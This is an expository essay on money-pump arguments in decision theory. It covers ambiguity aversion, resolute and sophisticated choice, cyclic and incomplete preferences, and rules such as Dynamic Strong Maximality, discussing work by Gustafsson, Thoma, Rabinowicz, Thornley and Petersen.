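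Now suppose that, before the draws are revealed, she will learn whether the two balls have the same colour. If they match, a bet on red pays the same with either urn, as does a bet on black, so she will no longer care which urn she bets on. If they differ, a bet on one colour from the known urn wins exactly when a bet on the other colour from the unknown urn wins.

Suppose she learns that the colours differ and still prefers red from the known urn to red from the unknown urn. Black from the unknown urn now pays exactly when red from the known urn does, and black from the known urn pays exactly when red from the unknown urn does, so she must prefer black from the unknown urn to black from the known urn. Whatever she learns, then, her preference for the known urn will disappear or reverse for at least one colour.

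Suppose this colour is red, and she would now pay more than $2 to bet on the known urn rather than the unknown one. She holds a ticket for red from the known urn, which carries a $1 charge. She can pay another dollar to keep this ticket and receive no further offer. If she doesn't, she will learn whether the colours match, and may then swap her ticket for one on red from the unknown urn, which carries no charge. She can predict that she would swap, because she would no longer prefer the known urn and the swap would save her $1. But for now she would rather pay the second dollar than end up with the unknown urn. So she in effect pays to avoid free information, even though she could have kept her ticket without the second payment by declining both offers.

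She loses because her ranking will change in a way she can predict, even though her preferences are never cyclic. The proof assumes that her preferences are complete and transitive both before and after she learns about the colours, and that after learning she compares bets only by what they pay in the cases that remain possible. It also assumes that she would accept some small cost to get a bet she prefers. This last assumption excludes people who use ambiguity only to break exact ties.

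Earlier arguments against ambiguity aversion made stronger assumptions. A 1988 proof by Seidenfeld relies on the strong form of backward induction, and a 2009 example by Al-Najjar and Weinstein assumes that the agent chooses naively. Elga and Gustafsson's problem is BI-terminating, so their argument assumes only that the agent is rational at nodes she can reach by rational choices. They also give a variant that works against naive and myopic choosers, and their argument applies to people who seek ambiguity as well as those who avoid it.

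They acknowledge that the loss alone doesn't prove irrationality. One would also have to show that suitable preferences without this sensitivity to ambiguity are safe from such pumps, and answer the many objections to treating exploitability as a sign of irrationality. Their proof also assumes that she will choose whatever she prefers after hearing about the colours. If she decided at the start to keep her ticket and stuck to that decision, she would save the second dollar.

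## The view that an agent should stick to a plan

The ambiguity-averse bettor could have saved money by resolute choice, which means making a plan and sticking to it. McClennen (1990) defended this approach in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. He derived two standard requirements of rational choice, ordering and independence, from several plausible conditions on how an agent chooses. But he argued that these conditions can conflict, and that weakening them to remove the conflict also removes the usual support for ordering and independence.

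He argues in part that sophisticated choosers can lose even though they look ahead, because they only predict their later choices when they could coordinate with their later selves. A resolute agent also looks ahead. As Rabinowicz describes the procedure, the agent considers every result it could reach, picks one that is worth choosing, and then makes the moves that lead there, rather than working backwards from the last choice.

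Suppose a resolute agent in the three cities plans on the first morning to stay in A. It stays there for 300 days and keeps all its money, while a sophisticated agent with the same preferences and travel options spends $300. In the Upfront Money Pump, a resolute agent can plan to decline all three offers and keep A for free. It prefers A to both A− and B, so it is happy to decline the first two offers as long as it expects to finish with A. Only the last refusal takes resolve, because the agent has to turn down C, which it prefers to A.

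### Choosing a plan when every result has a better one

The bettor knows which plan to adopt because, at the start, she prefers keeping her ticket without making the second payment to every other result. An agent with cyclic preferences has no such favourite, because for any result there is another it prefers. Rabinowicz points out that if the cycle is vicious, meaning that nothing in it is worth choosing, a resolute agent has no plan it could justify adopting. McClennen avoids this problem by assuming that some option is always worth choosing.

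One way to support that assumption is Gustafsson's rule for the naive chooser, the Uncovered-Choice Rule, which forbids only options that are "covered" by a rival. Thoma traces it to Miller's 1980 work on tournaments. In a tournament, a team is covered if it lost to a rival that also beat every team it beat. There is no reason to pick a covered team over that rival, and at least one team is always uncovered.

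In the three cities, A for $0 covers A for $3, because having more money in the same city never makes an option lose a comparison. Every other result that takes three or more trips is covered in the same way. A for $0 is not covered, because the only results that beat it are in C, and they all lose to B for $2, which A for $0 beats. Similar reasoning shows that C for $1 and B for $2 are not covered either. The agent may therefore plan to stay in A, to stop in C or to stop in B, and it will never spend more than $2.

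Not every rule for cyclic preferences gives this protection. Thoma discusses Schwartz's rule, which permits any option in the smallest group that no outside option can beat. In the three cities example, the agent prefers each result to the one with one fewer trip, but prefers A with nothing spent to the last result, A with $300 spent. All 301 results therefore form a single cycle, and Schwartz's rule permits all of them. An agent that followed the rule could plan to drive every day, stick to that plan, and end up in A with $300 spent.

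### Options already passed

Resolute choice conflicts with Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that past options don't affect what it is rational to choose now. A resolute agent may turn down C at the last offer because of a plan it made two offers earlier, even though it would take C if it faced the same offer without any earlier ones.

The usual argument for the principle is about sunk costs. Someone who has bought a concert ticket and then falls ill can't get the money back by going, so she should decide as if the ticket had been free. Gustafsson applies this to the third node of the standard pump, where the agent holds B and can pay for A−. The agent could once have kept A for free, but no choice it makes now can bring that option back. He adds that paying for something one could keep for free is irrational, but paying for something one can no longer have for free need not be. Robert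 Nozick, among others, has objected to the view that we should ignore sunk costs.

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, argued that options an agent has already passed can still matter. On his view, an agent that has run a risk has borne it, even if the bad outcome never came, and may take that into account afterwards. In one of his examples, a mother has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than pick one herself. After Abigail wins the toss, the mother prefers to give her the treat. If only the options ahead of her mattered, she would want to toss again.

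Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, so Abigail getting the treat after a fair toss and Abigail getting it without one are different outcomes. On that description, the mother's preference is about what she can still bring about, and it is consistent with Separability. The reply depends on how finely we may describe outcomes, but it is convincing here because fairness is the reason the mother would give. An agent that turns down C because it once planned to keep A would need a comparable reason.

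### Six ways of keeping to a plan

Gustafsson argues that resolute choice loses its plausibility once its defenders spell out how it works. He distinguishes six versions, three of which he finds in McClennen's writings. They differ in what happens at the third node of the Upfront Money Pump, where an agent that planned to keep A can trade it for C.

| Approach | What happens at the third node |
|---|---|
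| Counter-preferential | The agent still prefers C, but it keeps A. |
| Revision | Adopting the plan has changed the agent's preferences. It now prefers A and keeps it. |
| Constraint | Adopting the plan has left the agent unable to take C, so it keeps A. |
| Second-order | The agent still prefers C to A, but a separate preference for being steadfast leads it to keep A. |
| Fine-grained | The agent prefers keeping A as planned to taking C against the plan, so it keeps A. |
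| Conservative | The agent follows its plan only where it doesn't prefer to depart from it. It prefers C, so it takes C. |

Gustafsson's objection to the counter-preferential approach is that choosing against one's own preference is irrational. The descriptions of the outcomes should include everything the agent cares about, so the agent's preference for C should already reflect any value it places on keeping A.

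The revision approach avoids this problem because the agent no longer prefers C. But having to give up cyclic preferences to avoid the loss seems to confirm that something was wrong with them. In Gustafsson's words, "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments." This is a good objection to anyone defending cyclic preferences, though not to an agent that only wants to keep its money.

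The constraint approach depends on an implausible view of ability, because people who have made a plan can usually still break it, even if they never do. Gustafsson contrasts them with Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Sailing past the Sirens tied up was a separate option from sailing past them untied.

He makes a similar point against both revision and constraint. If an agent can change its preferences or abilities by adopting a plan, then adopting the plan is an extra option at the first node that the original pump doesn't contain. We could add this option to the decision tree, but we could also attach a cost to it. If the cost were high enough, the agent would not adopt the plan and would be back in the original pump.

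Rabinowicz rejects a general form of this objection. A resolute agent "is not a robot", he writes, because at each node it can still depart from its plan and must decide whether to follow it. Resolute choice is therefore a way of making the decisions already in the tree and adds no new ones. This reply seems right about an agent that merely intends to decline C, but it is weaker for the constraint approach, on which the agent can no longer depart from the plan.

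Gustafsson thinks that the second-order approach reduces to the fine-grained one. If the agent cares about being steadfast, that concern belongs among its ordinary preferences, and the options at the third node become "A, as planned" and "C, against the plan". He then questions why the agent should care about the plan at that point, since having made a plan is not by itself a reason to carry it out, and any reasons the agent had for making it no longer apply. The agent also preferred C to A when it made the plan, so it hasn't been tempted away from an earlier, wiser preference, as the bettor would be if she swapped her ticket.

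The agent might instead have a fine-grained preference not to be money pumped. Gustafsson considers the suggestion that this preference involves no sunk cost in the Upfront Money Pump, because it only has to make the agent decline the first offer, before the agent has lost anything. He replies that once the agent has declined, it can no longer be pumped, so the preference no longer affects its choices. The agent would then take C at the third node and B at the second. It can foresee this at the first node, so it should treat the chance of keeping A for free as already lost.

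The conservative approach doesn't help in this pump, but it could help an agent with a preferential gap if the agent follows its plan whenever it has no preference between its options. Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in departing from the plan there either. If the agent ruled out B− only because it could have had B, it no longer has that reason once B is gone. In a later online exchange, Gustafsson gave the same answer to someone who proposed a policy of this kind, saying that the earlier availability of a better option "should not concern you" now.

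### Whether a foreseen loss gives the agent a reason

The main reply to the objection about acting against preference is that the agent gains by being the kind of agent that keeps to its plans. Gauthier, who called McClennen's book groundbreaking in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), became a leading defender of keeping to plans. Gustafsson presents an argument from a later essay by Gauthier, on which the agent should compare the result of following its plan with what it would have faced if it had never adopted the plan. In the Upfront Money Pump, an agent without a plan would have paid for A−. At the third node, following the plan still gives the agent A, which is better, so the plan still serves the purpose for which the agent adopted it.

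Gustafsson answers that this comparison no longer applies at the third node, because A− is no longer available and the alternative to A is now C, which the agent prefers to A. The philosopher Michael Bratman made the same criticism. It is hard to answer if the question is what the agent should do at that moment, but it does not refute Gauthier's other point, which is that an agent unable to keep to its plan at the third node would have paid at the first.

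In the three-city example, the agent can have an ordinary reason to stick to its plan of staying in A on every day before the last, without any special resolve. Suppose it would pay at most $3 for each move round the cycle, and expects that if it breaks the plan, it will drive on every remaining day. If it broke the plan on day 299, it would end up in B and $2 poorer, though it prefers A to B. If it did so on day 298, it would end up back in A and $3 poorer. On day 297, breaking the plan would leave it in C and $4 poorer, which is more than it would pay to be in C rather than A.

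On day 300, however, it can drive to C for $1, and there are no later days on which it could go wrong. If it foresees that it would give in, the plan fails. On day 299 it would be choosing between C for $1 and B for $2, so it would drive, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day, back to the first. The agent saves $300 only if it can count on itself to turn down the trip on day 300, even though it wants to make that trip and no longer gains anything by refusing.

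The gain from resolve is clearer when someone else responds to the plan. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) proves this result for a simple agreement between a resolute party and another party who knows, before deciding whether to accept, if the resolute party plans to comply or exploit them. The resolute party plans to comply, the other party accepts, and both benefit from the agreement. If the resolute party could plan to exploit without losing the agreement, it would do at least as well by exploiting, and resolute choice would no longer favour compliance.

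An agent facing the Upfront Money Pump is in a similar position toward its own later choices. It can safely decline A− only if it knows that it will turn down C later. But the proof assumes that a resolute party can carry out its plan even when it would gain by breaking it. The proof therefore shows why an agent might want to be resolute, but not whether it is rational to keep to the plan once the other side has done its part. In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* (2022), Andreou examines two ways to argue that it can be. The first is that it can be rational not to reconsider a plan. The second is that ways of deliberating should be judged by their benefits, and that it is rational to act on a beneficial one even when it leads the agent to choose against its preferences.

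### Single choices and whole series

In a 2024 reply, Thoma instead applies the Uncovered-Choice Rule to all the results that a series of choices makes available. She proposes that an agent with cyclic preferences must not knowingly end up with a covered result. In the Upfront Money Pump, the agent would have to decline A−, but could then take either B or C. In the three cities example, it could intend to stay in A, then change its mind and drive to C, then change its mind again and drive to B. It would have to stop there, because driving on would bring it back to A with $3 less. Gustafsson's objection that having made a plan is no reason to follow it doesn't apply here, because the agent doesn't have to follow a plan.

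The agent still acts against a preference when it stops in B. Thoma argues that this should not trouble anyone who accepts the rule for a single choice among many options. If the agent could pick its final result from the whole list on the first morning, it would prefer another option to whatever it picked. This is a fair answer, but on day 300 only two results are left, and the rule applied to those two alone requires the agent to take the one it prefers. Her proposal works only if the rule applies to the whole series, including results that the agent can no longer reach.

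Andreou also judges whole series of choices, but she doesn't think preferences are a sufficient standard. People also sort options into categories such as good and terrible, and in her view a series of choices should not leave someone in a lower category than they could have reached. A small fee may not change the category, so Andreou adds the principle that it is irrational to end up with an option that is worse than another in one respect and otherwise identical. This forbids ending with A− when A was available. Thoma thinks her own rule gives the same result from preferences alone, provided that the preferences correctly reflect what the agent cares about.

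Both proposals reject time-slice rationality, the view that the requirements of rationality apply only to an agent at a single time. Hedden defended this view in a 2015 book. Rabinowicz also judges actions one at a time. He regards resolve as a useful ability that people have to different degrees and can train, though it usually weakens over longer periods. More of it would be good, but in his view someone who lacks it can still decide rationally at each moment.

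Rabinowicz thinks that a person who can't control her later choices is in much the same position as a married couple with shared property. Suppose the wife prefers B to A and A to C, and the husband prefers C to B. The wife trades A for B, the husband trades B for C, and the wife then pays to trade C for A. Together they have lost money, though neither has cyclic preferences and each made only trades they wanted. The comparison fits an agent with cyclic preferences less well, because that agent has a single set of preferences that stays the same over time. In a later paper, Rabinowicz suggests that exploitation schemes in general depend on the agent making decisions separately that it could have made together.

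In his own compromise, which he calls wise choice, the agent considers only plans that it expects to carry out if it adopts them. An agent that can trust itself through day 300 may then plan to stay in A, while one that can't may do no better than a sophisticated chooser. This is sensible advice for both agents, but it leaves open whether the first would be rational to stay in A on the last day.

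Bermúdez (2010) argues that resolute choice creates a conflict between using a theory of rationality to assess what agents do and using it to guide them as they act. Resolute choice looks compelling only when we are assessing. Over all 300 days, staying in A is clearly better than ending there with $300 gone. But the agent has to act on a particular day, when it can't obtain most of the results that made the plan attractive.

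Suppose two travellers are in B on the morning of day 3, with the same cyclic preferences, the same amount of money and the same 298 days ahead of them. One has just arrived from A by way of C and has spent $2. The other has always lived in B. By Decision-Tree Separability, the same choices are rational for both, since they can reach the same results. By Thoma's rule, the traveller who has always lived in B may pay $1 to move to A, but the other has to stay in B, because it could have stayed in A for nothing.

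## The view that incomplete preferences also lead to loss

The agent in the three cities keeps losing money because it always prefers another city to the one it lives in. An agent with a preferential gap does not always have another option it prefers, and its preferences need not be cyclic. Gustafsson argues that it can still end up paying for something it could have kept for free. His argument needs more premises than the one against cyclic preferences, and some of the extra premises are easier to reject.

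### What an extra dollar does

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, describe someone who could become a lawyer or a poet, but not both. Law pays better, poetry is more fulfilling, and she has no precise way of trading money against fulfilment. If she were indifferent between the two careers, an extra dollar for either would settle the choice, but it doesn't. Although she prefers law with the dollar to law without it, she is as torn as before between law with the dollar and poetry.

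Insensitivity to the dollar doesn't prove that someone has a gap, because their indifference might not be transitive. They might be indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and also between the free Austin trip and a Boston trip that costs $1, while preferring the free Boston trip to the one that costs $1. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) derives the exact rationality conditions under which arguments from such small changes reveal incompleteness. Gustafsson thinks the possibility of intransitive indifference makes little difference to money pumps, because an indifference that survives a small cost would expose an agent to them in the same way as a gap.

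Completeness is the requirement that preferences have no gaps. Gustafsson argues that it demands only a way of ranking any two options when the question comes up, so a limited mind can meet it without already having an opinion on every possible pair. A calculator can likewise add any two numbers without storing all the sums.

### The Single-Souring Money Pump

Suppose a graduate has a job at a law firm (A) and may give it up for a poetry fellowship (B). If she does, the firm will take her back, but she will have to pay $50 to register again (A−). She is torn between A and B, and also between B and A−, so neither switch goes against her preferences. But if she makes both, she is back in her original job and $50 poorer. Gustafsson credits this pump to the philosopher Ruth Chang, who described it in 1997.

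An agent with cyclic preferences can predict what it will choose at the last node. Foresight helps an agent with incomplete preferences less, because her preferences permit either option there, so she can't predict her choice from them.

The pump is non-forcing, because rationality doesn't require her to make either swap. This makes it a poor way to exploit her, since a trader who gave her B for A, an exchange he may not have wanted, might find that she kept B. It also weakens the charge of irrationality, because Gustafsson condemns preferences that force an agent to act irrationally in some possible situation, and hers don't force her to do anything here. She can stay in law, or move to poetry and stay there, without choosing something she likes less.

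If nobody is trying to exploit her, the trader's profit doesn't matter, and what she loses depends on how she decides when she is torn. If she tossed a coin each time, she would end up with A− a quarter of the time. Suppose she could change careers once a year for 40 years, at $50 a change, and a $50 difference never gave her a preference between law and poetry. With a coin toss every year, she would change about 20 times and spend about $1,000, although she could have had law for nothing or poetry for $50. If she had the same preferences but always stayed put when torn, she would spend nothing.

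### Why Gustafsson faults the first swap

Gustafsson argues that she should never leave the law firm in the first place, because the first swap is irrational even if she doesn't go back. He relies on four premises:

- Making both swaps while knowing the options is irrational, since she pays for what she could have kept for free. He calls this the Irrationality of Single Sourings.
- If a series of choices is irrational, and the agent's preferences and beliefs are not, then at least one choice in the series is irrational. This is the Principle of Rational Decomposition.
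- Decision-Tree Separability holds, so options she has already passed don't count.
- Whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what the agent will in fact do later, though it may depend on what she expects to do. This is the Principle of Future-Choice Independence.

Suppose that her preferences and beliefs are not irrational and that she makes both swaps. By the first two premises, one of the swaps is irrational. It can't be the second, because by then the free law job is gone and she doesn't prefer the fellowship to what she chooses. So the first swap is irrational. But if it is irrational when she later makes the second, it must also be irrational when she doesn't, because her later choice can't change whether the first swap was rational.

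Gustafsson calls the resulting rule Minimal Unidimensional Precaution. Under this rule, an agent who can have X now shouldn't pass it up for a later choice between a worse version of X and something the agent doesn't prefer to that worse version.

Rabinowicz has offered a counterexample to Rational Decomposition that treats a torn agent as undecided between two complete rankings. One ranks B above A, which supports the first swap, and the other ranks A− above B, which supports the second. But both rank A above A−, so both count against making the two swaps together. Gustafsson objects that the agent chooses myopically. Rabinowicz suggested repairing the example by making her wrongly confident that she would stay with B. Gustafsson answers that a rule against the whole series is no use to her if it never requires her to choose differently at any moment.

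Gustafsson changed his view when he adopted Future-Choice Independence. In 2016 he held that the earlier swap was irrational if the agent later went back, but not if the agent stayed with B. He now finds it implausible that later choices could determine whether a past choice was rational.

The rule protects the graduate from the Single-Souring Money Pump, because she keeps her job. But, oddly, it makes leaving for the fellowship irrational just because the firm would take her back for $50, an offer she can ignore. Without that offer, leaving would not be irrational, since she is torn between the job and the fellowship. Gustafsson would reply that leaving now could lead to something she considers worse than her current job, and can't lead to anything she considers better.

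### A pump for cautious agents

Precaution doesn't help in the Dual-Souring Money Pump, which Gustafsson credits to Hammond (1988). Suppose the graduate must use one of two agencies. One offers law for a fee or poetry for free, and the other offers poetry for a fee or law for free. Whichever she picks, she may pay for something the other agency would have given her for free. But she may also pay nothing, so this pump is non-forcing too, and an exploiter might only exchange one career for the other.

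Gustafsson's Precaution Money Pump turns the cautious rule against the agent who follows it. Suppose the graduate has her law job and receives up to four offers, and that accepting any of them ends the series:

1. She may pay $50 to confirm the law job (A−).
2. She may pay $100 to confirm it late (A−−).
3. She may take the fellowship for free (B).
4. She may take a late place on the fellowship for $50 (B−).

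If she ignores all four, she keeps the law job for free. She is torn between law and poetry at any of these prices. She works back from the last offer:

- At the fourth offer she would be choosing between the law job for free and the fellowship for $50. She is torn, so she might do either.
- At the third she could have the fellowship for free. Waiting might leave her paying $50 for it, and couldn't bring her anything she prefers to having it for free. Precaution tells her to take it.
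- At the second she would therefore be choosing between the law job for $100 and the free fellowship. She is torn again and might do either.
- At the first she can confirm the law job for $50. Waiting might leave her paying $100 for it, and the only other result is the fellowship, which she doesn't prefer to the law job for $50. So she pays the $50.

This pump is forcing. The gaps in her preferences leave her free to accept or refuse the second and fourth offers, but precaution requires her to accept the first, where she pays money to avoid her own later choices, as the tenant does when she renews her lease early.

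As with the Upfront Money Pump, the argument doesn't require her to trust herself after a mistake. Suppose she could reach all four offers without a mistake. Then declining the third would be a mistake, by the reasoning above, so she couldn't reach the fourth without one. Suppose instead that she could reach the third without a mistake. She would take the fellowship there and might do either thing at the second, so declining the first would be a mistake, and she couldn't reach the third without one. Finally, suppose she could get no further than the second without a mistake. Then declining the second would be a mistake, so she would pay $100 there, and she would rather pay $50 at the first. Declining the first offer is therefore a mistake in every case.

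If her gaps survived small differences in price at every level, this pump would have a ruinous version too.

### Where the argument is weakest

The table lists the premises of Gustafsson's argument for Completeness and marks the ones that seem most open to doubt.

| Premise | Also needed against cycles? | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Rational agents use backward induction at nodes they can reach without acting irrationally | Yes | |
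| Knowingly paying for what one could have kept for free is irrational | Yes | |
| Preferences that force an irrational act in one possible situation are irrational everywhere | Yes | |
| The series of choices is possible | Yes | |
| Decision-Tree Separability | Yes | Past options may matter |
| A gap survives some souring of at least one of the two options | No | |
| If a gap survives a souring of one option, it also survives some souring of the other | No | The gap may be lopsided |
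| Irrationality of Single Sourings | No | The agent may know what she will choose later |
| Principle of Rational Decomposition | No | |
| Principle of Future-Choice Independence | No | |

Unlike this argument, the argument against cycles assumes that a strict preference comes with some margin. Gustafsson includes the first premise about souring in his definition of a gap.

He calls the second one Symmetry of Souring Sensitivity. He argues that a gap reflects some perplexity about how two options compare, and that if this perplexity persists when one option is made slightly worse, it should also persist when the other is. The pump works only if it persists in both cases. Suppose that a lower salary in law would leave the graduate torn, but that any fee for the fellowship would make her choose law. At the fourth offer she would then keep the law job for free. At the third she might end up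 with either career, but at no cost. She would therefore have no reason to pay $100 at the second offer or $50 at the first. Gustafsson notes that symmetry seems to fail if someone cannot compare existing with never having existed, since there may be no worse version of never having existed. He sets this case aside because nobody faces such a choice. I find symmetry plausible for ordinary options and small sums of money.

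The doubt about precaution is more serious. Suppose the graduate knows that whenever she is torn she keeps what she has. At the fourth offer she would keep the law job. At the third she would be choosing between the fellowship and the law job, both for free, so she would keep the job again. She can foresee this, so she has no reason to pay at the first or second offer, and she keeps the job for free. She has used backward induction with accurate predictions, much as the sophisticated agent does in the standard pump. But Gustafsson's rule requires her to ignore those predictions and pay.

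He replies that none of his premises is about what the agent expects, so they should be just as plausible when she is certain. He thinks the objection gets its appeal from a different idea, that someone certain of following a tie-breaking rule would be irrational to depart from it. In his view, that idea conflicts with Separability.

I don't think this reply is enough, because her habit can be a reliable guide to what she will do even if rationality doesn't require her to follow it. This casts doubt on the premise called the Irrationality of Single Sourings. If she had excellent reason to expect that she would stay in poetry but then went back, she lost $50 through a mistaken prediction. Gustafsson excuses losses that come from not knowing the set-up, and it seems fair to excuse losses that come from not knowing one's own later choice too.

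Separability matters most at the fourth offer. A graduate who has just turned down the fellowship when it was free might, for that reason alone, refuse to pay $50 for it. If she can count on refusing, she keeps the law job at that point, so she again has no reason to pay earlier. Defenders of incomplete preferences often rely on policies like this. The forum post *There are no coherence theorems* points out that money-pump conclusions are not theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions that may be false.

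### Why transitivity depends on completeness

Completeness matters beyond cases like the graduate's because Gustafsson also uses it to defend Transitivity, the requirement that an agent who ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, must rank X at least as high as Z. Cyclic preferences violate Transitivity, but so do others. Suppose the coffee drinker with the sweet tooth no longer cares about having less sugar, only about taste. She is then indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but she still prefers three lumps to one. The Upfront Money Pump doesn't work on her because it needs a strict preference at every step. Mongin (2012) therefore observes in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that the classic argument fails to defend Transitivity.

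In 2010 Gustafsson extended the argument to such cases by replacing the options with lotteries. Suppose a draw with three possible results decides how many lumps the drinker gets.

| | First result | Second result | Third result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | Three lumps | One lump | Two lumps |
| Lottery 2 | One lump | Two lumps | Three lumps |
| Lottery 3 | Two lumps | Three lumps | One lump |

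If the first result comes up, she prefers what Lottery 1 gives her to what Lottery 2 gives her, and otherwise she is indifferent between them. It therefore seems that she should prefer Lottery 1 to Lottery 2. By the same reasoning, she should prefer Lottery 2 to Lottery 3, and Lottery 3 to Lottery 1. These preferences are cyclic, so the Upfront Money Pump works after all. The extra premise is a dominance principle, which says that one lottery is better than another if it is at least as good whatever happens and better in some case.

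This step can fail when preferences are incomplete. Suppose someone prefers law to teaching and teaching to poetry, but has a gap between law and poetry, so she ranks neither at least as high as the other. Her preferences violate Transitivity, but the dominance principle can't rank lotteries over the three careers in the same way, because one of the comparisons it relies on is between law and poetry. Gustafsson therefore needs a separate argument for Completeness to rule out such preferences. Completeness is a premise of his arguments for Transitivity and for the weaker requirement that covers only strict preferences, but his argument against strict cycles doesn't need it.

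Gustafsson had drawn the same connection in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016). His example compares a career as a clarinettist with one in law. A person's preferences between the two might be incomplete, or they might be complete but indeterminate, meaning it is unsettled which complete ranking the person has. He argued that the money-pump argument for Transitivity fails if rational preferences may be incomplete, but works if they must be complete but may be indeterminate. So anyone who rejects the Precaution Money Pump can still accept the case against cyclic preferences, but loses this defence of Transitivity as a whole.

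### Gaps and gambles

Gaps can also lead to a loss without the Precaution Money Pump. Suppose we replace the outcome of three lumps in the table of lotteries with law at an extra dollar, one lump with law at the usual salary, and two lumps with poetry. The would-be lawyer or poet prefers law with the extra dollar to law at the usual salary, and is torn between either of these and poetry. Suppose also that she treats any result on which she is torn as if nothing were at stake. She then prefers Lottery 1 to Lottery 2, Lottery 2 to Lottery 3, and Lottery 3 to Lottery 1. Her preferences among the lotteries form a cycle even though her preferences among the careers don't, so she would pay in the Upfront Money Pump.

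Francis and Gustafsson use a similar set of lotteries to argue against this way of dealing with gaps. They note that money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best pumps against cycles, so we can reject cyclic preferences here without first ruling out gaps. The fault is in how she compares the lotteries, since all three give her the same chances of the same careers.

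Francis and Gustafsson defend a principle called Stochastic Dominance, which is roughly that an agent should prefer one gamble to another if it gives her outcomes she prefers with the same probabilities. Suppose one gamble makes her a lawyer on heads and a poet on tails, and a second swaps the two careers and adds a dollar either way. Under Stochastic Dominance, she should prefer the second gamble. Under a rival principle, Statewise Maximality, she may have no preference, because however the coin lands, she won't prefer the second gamble's outcome to the first's. Francis and Gustafsson answer that she should look at what she cares about, since both gambles offer the same fulfilment overall and the second offers more money.

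They also give a more formal argument, using an apple, an orange and poison. If a coin toss decides whether someone gets the apple or the poison, it shouldn't matter to her which side brings which. The same goes for the orange and the poison. From this they derive that the same holds for the apple and the orange, even if she can't compare the two fruits. Improving both fruits slightly should then make the gamble better. The derivation relies on Transitivity, which they accept may be less compelling if gaps are rationally permissible, though they still find it more compelling than Statewise Maximality.

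## The view that incomplete preferences are safe if past options count

The graduate torn between law and poetry loses $50 only if she gives up her law job for the fellowship and later pays to get it back. By then she can't have the law job without the fee, and Gustafsson holds that this past option no longer counts. If she lets it count, she has a reason to refuse the second swap. Refusing doesn't go against her preferences, because she doesn't prefer the law job with the fee to the fellowship.

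In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley turned this idea into a general policy of never choosing an option you rank strictly below one you previously turned down. When the graduate leaves for poetry, she turns down the law job with no fee (A). She ranks the law job with a $50 fee (A−) below it, so under the policy she can't go back. She can still stay in law, or move to poetry and remain there. She would spend at most $50 over 40 years, compared with about $1,000 if she chose by tossing a coin.

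### Why the policy never conflicts with a preference

Thornley assumes that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows in advance which trades it will be offered, and can use backward induction. Suppose it could have kept A but gave it up for a later choice between B and C. Since it looked ahead, it would have done this only if at least one of B and C did not rank below A.

Suppose the policy made the agent act against a preference. For instance, the agent might prefer B to C, but have to take C because B ranks below A. By transitivity, C would also rank below A. Both options would then be worse than A, which contradicts what we said about why the agent passed up A. The same reasoning works for any number of options. Any option that ranks below a forbidden option is also forbidden, so the policy never makes the agent take something it likes less than an option it has to refuse.

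The proof fails without transitivity. An agent with cyclic preferences that followed the policy in the Upfront Money Pump would have to act against a preference at the last offer, just as a resolute agent does. The agent also needs to know which options lie ahead. Suppose the fellowship unexpectedly closes the day after the graduate accepts it, and her only options are to pay $50 or $100 to return to law. Both rank below the job she gave up, so the policy forbids both and gives her no guidance. Thornley would blame a loss like this on her ignorance rather than on her preferences.

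The policy also removes the reason for paying in the Precaution Money Pump, because it forbids the graduate from later paying for the fellowship or paying more for the job. A graduate who declines the first offer can therefore end up only with law or poetry, without paying for either.

The policy still allows her to pay the first $50, though, because she has not yet turned anything down. Thornley later proposed a broader rule, called Caprice, which forbids any series of trades whose result ranks below that of another available series and lets the agent choose arbitrarily among the rest. Under Caprice, she can't pay for the job while she can still keep it for free.

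### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Petersen (2023) formally states a rule of this kind in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* and proves what it achieves. A later paper by Petersen, *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*, is forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*.

The proofs mostly assume Suzumura consistency, a condition weaker than transitivity. Suppose an agent ranks each option in a chain at least as high as the next, and the chain leads back to where it started. Suzumura consistency requires that no step in the chain is a strict preference. This excludes cyclic preferences but allows the agent to leave some pairs of options unranked.

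For a single choice, Petersen uses the philosopher Richard Bradley's rule of Strong Maximality. The agent drops every option that ranks below another, and then drops any option it considers exactly as good as one it has dropped. Suppose someone is indifferent between two law firms, prefers a poetry residency to the second firm, and cannot rank the residency against the first. They drop the second firm because the residency is better, then drop the first because it is exactly as good as the second, which leaves only the residency.

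Under Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent also considers past options. From the plans that are acceptable now, she picks any that was not worse than another such plan at an earlier point. Past options only narrow the choice among acceptable plans, so they never override a preference. Once the graduate is in poetry, both staying and paying to return are acceptable if she looks only ahead. But returning was worse than keeping the law job when she still had it, so she stays.

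| How the agent chooses | Rule it follows | What Petersen proves |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Strong Maximality | No series of choices with known results can force it into a loss. |
| Naive | Dynamic Strong Maximality | It never ends with less than it could have had. This also holds under uncertainty if the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. |
| Sophisticated | Strong Maximality | It may still fail to reach an acceptable result. |
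| Sophisticated | Dynamic Strong Maximality | It reaches an acceptable result, even if the chance of an event depends on what the agent plans to do afterwards. |

The myopic agent is safe only from forcing pumps. It could still switch from law to poetry and back at a cost of $50, because its rule permits both swaps. The result for naive choosers is more striking, because a naive agent with cyclic preferences loses by abandoning its plan for something it prefers. Under Dynamic Strong Maximality, a plan that is acceptable at the start stays acceptable, and any plan the agent accepts later was also acceptable at the start.

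Sophisticated choosers have a different problem because backward induction gives no answer at a node where the agent is torn. Rabinowicz proposed in 1995 that the agent should solve the rest of the tree separately for each option it might take there, and then compare the solutions. This can go wrong if the agent follows Strong Maximality alone. Suppose the person with two law firms and a residency chooses first between the residency and law, and only then between the firms. When she considers the case where she would join the first firm, she compares that firm only with the residency, so she doesn't rule it out. She would have ruled it out if she had compared all three options at once. This example requires non-transitive preferences, since with transitive preferences she would also prefer the residency to the first firm.

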